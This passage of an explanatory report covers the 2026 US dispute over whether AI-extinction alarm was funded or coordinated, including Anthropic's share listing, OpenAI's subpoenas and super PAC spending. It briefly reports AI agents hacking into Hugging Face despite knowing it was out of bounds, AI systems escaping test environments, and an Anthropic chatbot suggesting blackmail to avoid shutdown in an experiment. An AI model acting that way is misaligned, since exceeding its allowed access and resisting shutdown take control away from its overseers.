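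But Alexander goes too far when he calls every story of a corporate motive "clearly false". In the version Marc Andreessen took from Yandle, the bootleggers profit because the Baptists are sincere, so we would expect many worried academics whether or not companies were exploiting them. Alexander also writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had ties to a major AI company, though he mentions that Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023.

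### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and it concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

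According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center complained that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of PauseAI, whose organizations both want to halt development of the most powerful AI. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Gary Marcus, who knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said they "disagree on almost everything". The signatures therefore show that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but they don't show how many of those people fear extinction.

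The statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safety movement does marketing for the AI companies. Much of that movement tried to embarrass Anthropic the day before the largest stock market listing in history. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was trying to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful.

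But the signatories also accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which is close to what David Sacks had said a year earlier. They agree with him that Anthropic profits from talking about danger, but disagree about whether the danger is real. They also disagree with him about the lobbying, since Sacks thought Anthropic was pushing too many rules on the industry and the Center thought it was weakening the rules. A company that wanted only rules it already met could draw both criticisms.

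*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, writing as So8res, 2026) describes an interview that fits the marketing theory badly. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked instead about what Coxon had meant, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He had earlier told Axios that it was 25%. Soares considered the reply to Cooper evasive. Someone using extinction as advertising would probably have said yes, although a chief executive about to sell shares also had reasons to sound calm.

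The quarrel between Anthropic and the groups attacking it is a much weaker answer to the accusation that a network of donors and nonprofits spreads fear of AI. Those groups are nonprofits of the kind on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map, and donors with that aim could pay them to criticise an AI company as easily as to praise one.

### Republicans and Democrats

Advocates answer the accusation of partisanship by pointing to their Republican allies. Steve Bannon and Ted Cruz are the famous examples from September 2026, but Republicans had opposed what the industry wanted on AI before then. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, who said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill when she voted for it and was "adamantly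 OPPOSED". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter asking the US Senate to remove the ban.

Advocates shouldn't count all of this as support for their warnings. Greene objected that the ban violated states' rights, and Paxton wanted Texas to keep regulating lightly. A person can hold either view and still think talk of extinction is silly.

The FRONTIER Act is better evidence. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in July 2026. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, the bill defines catastrophic risk and would apply nationally much of what SB 53 and a similar New York law require. A Republican was therefore sponsoring a bill about catastrophe before Coxon posted anything, which is hard to explain if Democrats invented the issue for the midterms. They may still have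 used the issue once it became popular.

### Anthropic's answer to Sacks

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post in which Anthropic executive Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that Sacks said in a later post that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a "foe" of the administration. Clark replied that he was perplexed and would prefer a single federal standard. This addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but a federal standard can favour large companies too.

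A week later Amodei published a longer defence, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it to protect start-ups. Anthropic's revenue had grown from an annual rate of $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so it had asked for a rule that applied to itself and spared smaller firms. A company following Stigler's theory would want a rule that burdened smaller firms. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, which doesn't cover every duty in the law.

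He also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument applies to most start-ups, which build products on someone else's model, but not to the few that train their own. Those are competitors, and Anthropic would lose little if they failed. Amodei said that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. It probably did, but he also wanted to keep American chips out of China, which would slow some of Anthropic's strongest rivals.

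Much of the rest of Amodei's statement was about Anthropic's loyalty to the administration. He listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and advisers who had served in the first Trump administration. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an Anthropic model less politically biased than most competitors. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the statement as an answer to Sacks's separate complaint about "woke AI". These points answer the charge that Anthropic was the administration's enemy, but they are irrelevant to whether it was frightening people for profit.

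Amodei responded to the accusation of fear-mongering without arguing that the fear was justified. He didn't mention extinction or defend the essay in which Clark had called himself "deeply afraid". That may have been good politics. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that he met Trump officials and senators from both parties in December and talked about America and its allies winning the AI race. But his response left Sacks's main claim about the alarm unanswered, and critics could cite it as another example of Anthropic stressing danger to some audiences and playing it down to others.

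### OpenAI's subpoenas

Advocates counter that critics talk about motives to avoid talking about the danger. James Lewis's CSIS essay is a fair example. But advocates do this too. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

Advocates also say that powerful companies use questions about motive to intimidate them. Their main example began in early August 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed the nonprofit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode had three employees and was sponsoring SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

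The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and any messages between Musk, Encode and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to *OpenAI #15*, another of thezvi's newsletters. It also asked for everything Encode had on SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI", as *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported.

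At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the lawsuit, according to the news summary site Particle News. One was the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk was funding him, he would have answered "man I wish", according to Fortune (2025). He said OpenAI had instead demanded, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

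Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company became suspicious when several organisations opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon called the subpoenas a normal part of preserving evidence and denied any intimidation. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it and "wasn't behind SB 53", according to The Decoder. He said the documents sought about Musk and Zuckerberg didn't exist.

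Kwon's explanation accounts for some of these demands much better than others. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a supporting brief. Musk had also publicly backed SB 1047, the earlier California bill, so OpenAI had some reason to wonder about his connection to its successor. But OpenAI could have asked about Encode's funding and its contact with Musk without asking for all of its documents on a bill that OpenAI opposed. The demands made to six groups outside the lawsuit are even harder to justify.

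Calvin refused to hand over the documents, according to Briefly's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door*, and kept quiet about the subpoena until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, Encode formally answered that it received no money from Musk, and OpenAI neither contested this nor tried to enforce the subpoena. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Kwon kept pursuing Musk, and in April 2026 he asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate what he called Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

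The subpoenas were a burden on the groups, whatever OpenAI intended. Calvin said Encode's free lawyers saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and Particle News reported that some of the groups had trouble getting insurance. The episode is strong evidence against a joint campaign by AI companies and safety groups, since one of the largest companies used its lawyers to investigate groups that wanted it regulated.

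Asking in public who funds an advocacy group is ordinary scrutiny. Advocates who answer that question by bringing up OpenAI's subpoenas are changing the subject, because Sacks, Weiss-Blatt and the newspaper columnists have no power to demand anyone's emails.

### Nathan Lambert's middle position

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, accepts parts of both sides' accounts in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thinks the September episode was "an opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign. Coxon had arranged a newspaper exclusive in advance, and Lambert suspects Coxon also told advocacy groups that morning and asked them to share the post, which Lambert considers normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about extinction, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert admits all this looks like a well-run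 campaign, but he doubts anyone involved expected the post to spread so widely, and he thinks most politicians simply joined in once it had.

Lambert says it spread because the public had become receptive by September, after years in which attempts to raise alarm had little effect. The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had persuaded outsiders that AI might matter to them. After that, Lambert says, "fear sells", because it is the simplest story and the hardest to ignore.

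Lambert believes Coxon is sincere and criticises people who went looking for clues in his account data. But he also thinks that staff at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Critics could therefore explain the alarm without alleging dishonesty or hidden money. The researchers were right for years about how fast AI would improve, when most people doubted them, and may now trust their own predictions too much.

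Lambert puts the chance of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", mainly because he expects what he calls lossy self-improvement. He thinks AI will speed up AI research, but that each round will bring smaller gains than the laboratories expect. People will still have to allocate resources and run organisations, he argues, and models that are superhuman at mathematics or programming will remain weak at intuition and creativity. This is mostly an argument about speed. If Lambert is right, people will have more time to prepare, but a slower path to superintelligence could still end badly, and he doesn't explain why slower progress would make the risk negligible.

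One commenter made the related objection that the Hugging Face break-in had already shown a loss of control without any self-improvement. The commenter quoted a report by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, which found that the agents knew the hacking was out of bounds and sometimes expressed hesitation, but rarely held back. Lambert interprets the same behaviour more hopefully, as agents attempting their assigned task with skills nobody knew they had.

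He thinks other dangers, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological threats, are serious and worth debating, and that it is harmful to dismiss them because no such disaster has happened yet. He worries that the extinction argument will make that debate harder, because people who want AI built quickly can now dismiss every concern as the delusion of "doomers". He also has a stake in the debate, because he supports open models and expects that governments would severely restrict them if somebody deliberately used one to hack a company.

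Lambert still wants laboratories to reveal more about how their models behave, and the law to punish them if they commit crimes, even by accident. SB 53 already requires some of that disclosure. A voter who thinks the extinction warnings are hype could therefore reasonably back the law, so its supporters don't have to convince anyone that AI might kill everybody.

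## Who pays to shape opinion about AI

Financial records provide a partial test of David Sacks's claim that a few rich donors paid for Americans' distrust of AI. They also cover his allies, who want AI built quickly and also spent heavily before the 2026 midterms. A fair comparison covers who gave the money on each side, how much they gave, what it paid for, and whether the public could find out.

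Whether a group must name its donors depends on the type of organisation. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A nonprofit registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can advertise about policy, and to some extent about candidates, without naming its donors, so critics call its funds "dark money". Both sides of the AI dispute pair super PACs with a 501(c)(4).

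### Grants for AI safety

The largest donor on the safety side is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, roughly 12% of the $2.8 billion it gave in total. These figures are approximate because they come from *Coefficient Giving*, an entry on the machine-written reference site Longterm Wiki, and the entry relies on an analysis posted to the forum LessWrong. *Longtermist Funders*, a page on a similar site, puts its 2024 giving to AI safety at about $50 million and estimates that Coefficient supplies around 60% of the field's outside funding.

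Much of this money pays for research. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes Coefficient's support for Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Epoch AI, which measures how fast the technology is improving, has received at least $34.6 million from Coefficient since March 2025, almost two-thirds of it in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

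Sacks could reply that research also shapes opinion, since journalists quote it, and Redwood's findings about the Hugging Face break-in did become part of the public argument. But OpenAI chose Redwood for that work, and OpenAI had no reason to hire a propagandist against itself. No critic's total includes what the AI companies spend on their own published research and advertising, which should also count if Redwood's grant counts as money spent on opinion.

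The donors' interests deserve more attention than they usually get. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of AI safety, were also early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, and Anthropic has now done so. Most of that money may well go to other causes, but some of the people funding warnings about AI will have become rich from selling it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Berger joined to research global public health and was at first a bit sceptical of the focus on AI risk.

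### What the critics' totals include

Sacks put the amount of "propaganda money" at $1 billion, which Roytburg linked to the fortunes of Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. That figure is probably the right order of magnitude for all donations to AI safety to date. If Coefficient's $336 million was about 60% of the outside funding, the total up to 2024 was around $560 million, and donors have given a good deal since. But Sacks was wrong to call it propaganda money, because a large part of it paid for technical research, including work at universities.

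*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gives a much bigger number. It counts $5.9 billion that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic have already spent, plus $37.8 billion in pledges.

Most of the $5.9 billion has nothing to do with AI. The largest item, $3.9 billion, is everything Coefficient has granted to any cause, including malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. If 12% of that went to AI safety, the relevant amount is about $470 million. The share may have risen since 2024, but even if it had doubled, about $3 billion of the total would be unrelated to AI.

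Bull Moose also counts $611 million in political donations. The donors it lists include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who sits on Anthropic's board. Hoffman doesn't fit well on a list of people frightening the public about AI, because he co-founded an AI company and wrote a book about how much good AI will do. Both men give to Democrats for many reasons, and a donation to defeat Trump isn't spending on AI.

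The report's point about Moskovitz is better. By the report's count, he has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats, which gives Republicans a fair reason to ask whether the groups he supports are as nonpartisan as they claim. The donations would be stronger evidence of a partisan campaign if those groups had also favoured Democrats, but several of them have worked with Republicans who want AI rules.

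Bull Moose described its numbers differently when it publicised them. In the report's summary, 99.8% of the $611 million went to Democrats. In Buzzetti's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the 99.8% refers to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group of donors. The release also claims that the donors spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", which can't be true if $3.9 billion of it was Coefficient's grants. And it presents the pledges as $40 billion for a fight "to manipulate American public opinion". Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but that doesn't commit them to spending it on politics or AI.

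Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the New York Post for repeating these totals. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI, an industry-backed group, without telling readers who funds it. Bull Moose, whose arithmetic is bad regardless of its connections, shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million.

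### Journalists and video creators

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets a significant part of its money from Coefficient, supports reporters who cover AI. It pays for individual stories and the salaries of fellows who work in newsrooms for up to two years. Fellows have worked at Bloomberg, NBC News, *Time* and The Guardian, among others. A hostile article, Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, takes the average in its headline from Tarbell's own public figures and puts the largest grants at $20,000 a story.

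Tarbell's rules, as Dossier reports them, are fairly strict. Independent judges score the applications, and donors take no part. Tarbell's staff don't see or shape a story before publication, and the story carries a line disclosing the grant. But when the judges disagree, the staff decide who gets the money.

Dossier argues that funders don't need to edit reporters' copy to shape coverage if they can choose which reporters to fund. This is correct, and the network accusation rests on the same selection effect. Testing whether the grants have tilted coverage would require comparing funded stories with unfunded ones from the same newsrooms, or examining the pitches Tarbell rejected. Dossier does neither, and it doesn't name a funded story with a factual error.

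Safety groups have also begun to pay video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised September's Pro-Human Assembly, has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that time was about AI's effects on society.

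ControlAI's figures are good evidence for the critics, because hardly anyone watched its warnings until it paid to reach someone else's audience. The figures measure reach, though, and ControlAI doesn't seem to have bought the presenters' opinions. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said after the sponsorship that he leans towards thinking "it’s silly to think AI would kill us". The Frame Fellowship's rule sets only a topic, and a creator could satisfy it with videos about jobs.

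A sensational title can also attract an audience without a donor paying for it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

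### Public First and the money from Anthropic

The safety side's main political network is Public First, which was announced in November 2025. It includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Public First Action and super PACs that back candidates from both parties. It set out to raise at least $50 million.

Anthropic gave Public First $20 million. The total may be higher, because Anthropic was already a known donor in the spring, and the $20 million gift that Reuters reported on 22 July could be a second one. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records, reports that Anthropic's money goes to the nonprofit on condition that none of it pays for election work. The condition limits Anthropic's direct role in elections more than Public First's, because if Anthropic's money covers policy campaigns, Public First can spend other donors' money on elections.

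Dario Amodei also gave the super PAC $1 million of his own money. The gift became public in July, when *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it. Press accounts put his staff's donations at between $1.26 million and $2.2 million. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) tried to establish the total from FEC records. The site is automated and uses an Anthropic model as its judge, but anyone can repeat the addition. It found that four employees gave $2,149,900 in total: $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, $400,000 from Jan Leike and $250,000 from a fourth, Joseph. Some outlets count a fifth donor, and a gift too small to appear among the top 40 from Anthropic's staff would explain most of the difference between that total and $2.2 million.

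Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it neglected safety. His donation fits that complaint, but it also supports a policy that his current employer wants. The filings don't show whether he gave out of concern for safety, to help his employer, or both.

Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that the group's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

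### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network, started in August 2025, before Public First existed. By April 2026 it claimed $140 million in contributions and commitments. FEC filings don't show commitments until the money arrives. The main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Others include the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

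Sledge calculated that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had written an AI safety bill. Leading the Future then became much more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, gives its general election spending as $7.4 million by 26 October, with $34 million still in the bank. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. These totals come from pre-election filings and omit the final week, when Leading the Future could have spent a lot more.

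The network has also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. If so, the public can see that the super PAC had the money but can't trace all of it.

Little of the spending by AI super PACs seems designed to change anyone's mind about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The purpose is to make members of Congress grateful to the super PACs or afraid of them, whichever party wins. The newsletter Obsolete traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC used whatever attacks worked best and never mentioned crypto. Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's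 policy chief, helped design that campaign. Most of the super PAC money therefore doesn't belong in a comparison of what each side spends on public opinion, though it matters a great deal to what Congress does.

OpenAI denies that Leading the Future speaks for it. The company says it has given the group no money and that the Brockmans' $25 million was a personal donation. Lehane helped set up the group but says he does not help run it. But Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, who says congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants". The head of Leading the Future's affiliate also called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, though OpenAI denied that it was one.

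Brockman's gift was similar in kind to Amodei's but 25 times as large. A critic who treats one as the company's money should treat the other the same way. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has also given company money, and has said so.

Critics of the two sides disagree about which one Anthropic belongs to. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers, including Anthropic, and their leaders gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. Bull Moose counts Anthropic among that industry's enemies. Critics can therefore cite the same donation as evidence that Big Tech is buying Congress or that doomers are. AI donations were a small part of the money in the election. Techdirt's *Don’t Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) puts the money raised by all political committees since January 2025 at $6.3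 billion, about 35 times the $180 million.

### Build American AI

Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future, tries to change public opinion. It began with a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. It doesn't have to name its donors, but filings show it had received $500,000 from the super PAC by the end of 2025.

The group says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking for people's contact details, so each name cost about a dollar. The people are probably real, but entering an email address in a form presented as a way to help America "beat China" shows little commitment. Transformer has a stake in the wider dispute because Tarbell publishes it, but here it relied on Google's and Meta's own advertising data, which others can check.

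In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote in WIRED about an offer she had received from SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI. SM4 was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The industry's supporters were thus also offering to pay people to spread fear, but about China's progress in AI rather than AI itself. It is not known how many people accepted.

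On 16 November, Philip Dowdell reported on a bigger operation in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* He identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, mostly without saying so. Their links passed through the same tracking address, which he traced to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to Sacks. Schachtel also publishes Dossier, the newsletter that attacked Tarbell for paying journalists.

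The tracking address is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't identify the clients. There were probably several. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the administration was right about selling chips to China, and OpenAI's allies are unlikely to have paid for the first. Three of the promoted articles argued for the safety side. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), an earlier investigation by the same outlet, had weaker evidence. It reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to restrict chip exports, which suggests coordination but doesn't show payment.

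### "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb"

The most serious allegation about either side's money concerns two accounts on X. One, called "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and was violent and absurd. It claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling. In reply to a warning about AI, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later somebody attacked Sam Altman's home, and people associated with Leading the Future blamed the attack on this kind of rhetoric.

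Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, linked both accounts to Build American AI. Reports of their investigation differ on how close the link was. Obsolete says they "connected" the accounts to the group. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, published a newsletter titled *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The title accuses Leading the Future, a super PAC, of paying for the posts, but the text claims only that the accounts had ties to "people connected to" the super PAC. The newsletter's main evidence is that almost everyone who amplified the content was an affiliate of Leading the Future, including Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders. It also names Jason Kwon of OpenAI, who had defended the company's subpoenas.

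That pattern is suspicious, since an independent joke account would normally attract a more varied audience. It isn't proof, because people share posts they like without paying for them. An invoice, registration details or an admission from a contractor would settle who was behind the accounts.

Leading the Future's best-known response concerns a different incident. A week before Lorenz's WIRED article, Johnston reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used invented, AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the relationship. That may be true, though such an arrangement would also help a group that wanted to deny involvement later. Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project reports any response from Leading the Future about "John Doomer".

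If Lorenz and Johnston are right, this is inauthentic amplification in the strict sense, and the people faking an extreme fear of AI were working for opponents of AI safety advocates. A reader who came across "John Doomer" in the spring and concluded that AI safety advocates were dangerous cranks would have been responding to a different kind of manufactured alarm from the one Sacks complains about.

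### What the records can show

| Money | Amount | What it mainly pays for | Can the public see the donor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI safety grants, 2017–2024 | About $336 million | Research and institutes | Yes |
| Tarbell's story grants | Up to $20,000 each | Reporting on AI | Yes, in a line with the story |
| Future of Life Institute's creator fund | $100,000 a month planned | Videos and other content | Yes, the institute runs it openly |
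| Anthropic's gift to Public First | $20 million, perhaps more | Policy campaigns outside elections | Yes, but other donors can stay hidden |
| Amodei and four Anthropic staff to Public First | $3.15 million | Elections | Yes |
| Leading the Future | $140 million claimed by April 2026 | Elections | Mostly |
| Build American AI | $10 million campaign | Advertising and influencers | Mostly not |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Unknown | Influencers' posts | Mostly not |

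A total for each side would be meaningless, because the rows cover different years and different kinds of spending. Safety donors have spent more over the past decade and have built institutions that supply experts and research. Leading the Future's $140 million is much less, but donors gave or promised it within about eight months, mainly for elections.

The industry's groups also look worse on disclosure, but some of that difference may come from who has done the investigating. Johnston's Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, and Transformer belongs to Tarbell. Critics of the safety movement have mostly studied grants that the donors had already published. Nobody seems to have searched for hidden tracking links among the safety side's influencers as persistently, so the failure to find a "John Doomer" among its allies is weaker evidence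 of good behaviour than it appears.

Dates can help show whether funding led people to an opinion or went to people who already held it. It would be worth knowing if a researcher began warning about extinction only after receiving a large grant. Amodei was discussing superintelligence years before he had a company, so no grant explains why he worries.

Spending totals are very weak evidence of persuasion. Leading the Future attacked Bores for months. Just before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had increased his support, but he lost. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though a losing candidate might say this whether or not it was true. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super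 PACs had backed also lost in November. Public First called the losses "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans did badly that year whether or not they had AI money.

A grant doesn't make a finding false, but Coefficient's support for Redwood is a good reason to check Redwood's account of the Hugging Face break-in carefully against the records of what the agents did. OpenAI holds those records and has a strong reason to correct any exaggeration.

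## Whether the alarm of 2026 was coordinated or faked

A week after Coxon's post, the editorial board of Issues & Insights, a conservative opinion site, argued that a story suddenly becomes a hot topic only when a person or organisation is behind it, so the panic over AI "can't be organic". In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, Welborn (2026) passed the editorial on to readers of the blog HotAir.

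This argument overrates publicists, who try to start sensations every week and nearly always fail. People look for an organiser only when a story takes off. The editorial itself lists earlier warnings from Stephen Hawking and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all far more famous than Coxon. The 2023 extinction statement had an organiser, a press release and hundreds of eminent signers, but the reaction was far smaller than in September 2026. Coxon told Wired that his success was "basically a question of timing". According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he was referring to the recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments.

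He may still have had help, and there is some direct evidence that a public relations firm was working for him. People who suspect the alarm was faked can also point to a network of Chinese accounts that X announced 12 days before his post.

### The exclusive

Coxon planned his announcement. Gizmodo reports that he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. An exclusive gives one newspaper time to prepare and check a story before its rivals hear of it, and in return the source usually gets a longer and more prominent article. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article on the marketing trade site ContentGrip, calls the combination of Coxon's post and the Journal's story a "hybrid launch".

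The exclusive also gave broadcasters a second person to interview. On Wednesday 9 September, PBS News Hour interviewed a Journal reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon spoke to Axios the same day, and Wired and *Time* also interviewed him. On Thursday he appeared on The Megyn Kelly Show in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe* (2026), which the show called his first long-form interview. The same day, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

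This was coordination, but an ordinary kind. Someone who resigns in protest wants people to hear about it, and readers could see that the Journal had the story early.

Nathan Lambert suspects that Coxon also tipped off advocacy groups on the morning of the post, and writes in Interconnects that the people Coxon told "could have included some prominent politicians". Lambert is guessing, and cites no message or witness. A tip that morning would help explain why some politicians reacted so fast, but Bernie Sanders, for example, was repeating a position he already held and had little need for advance notice.

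The newsletter Obsolete dismissed the suspicions that week as "conspiracy theories", but some evidence for one of them emerged two weeks later.

### What Pirate Wires reported

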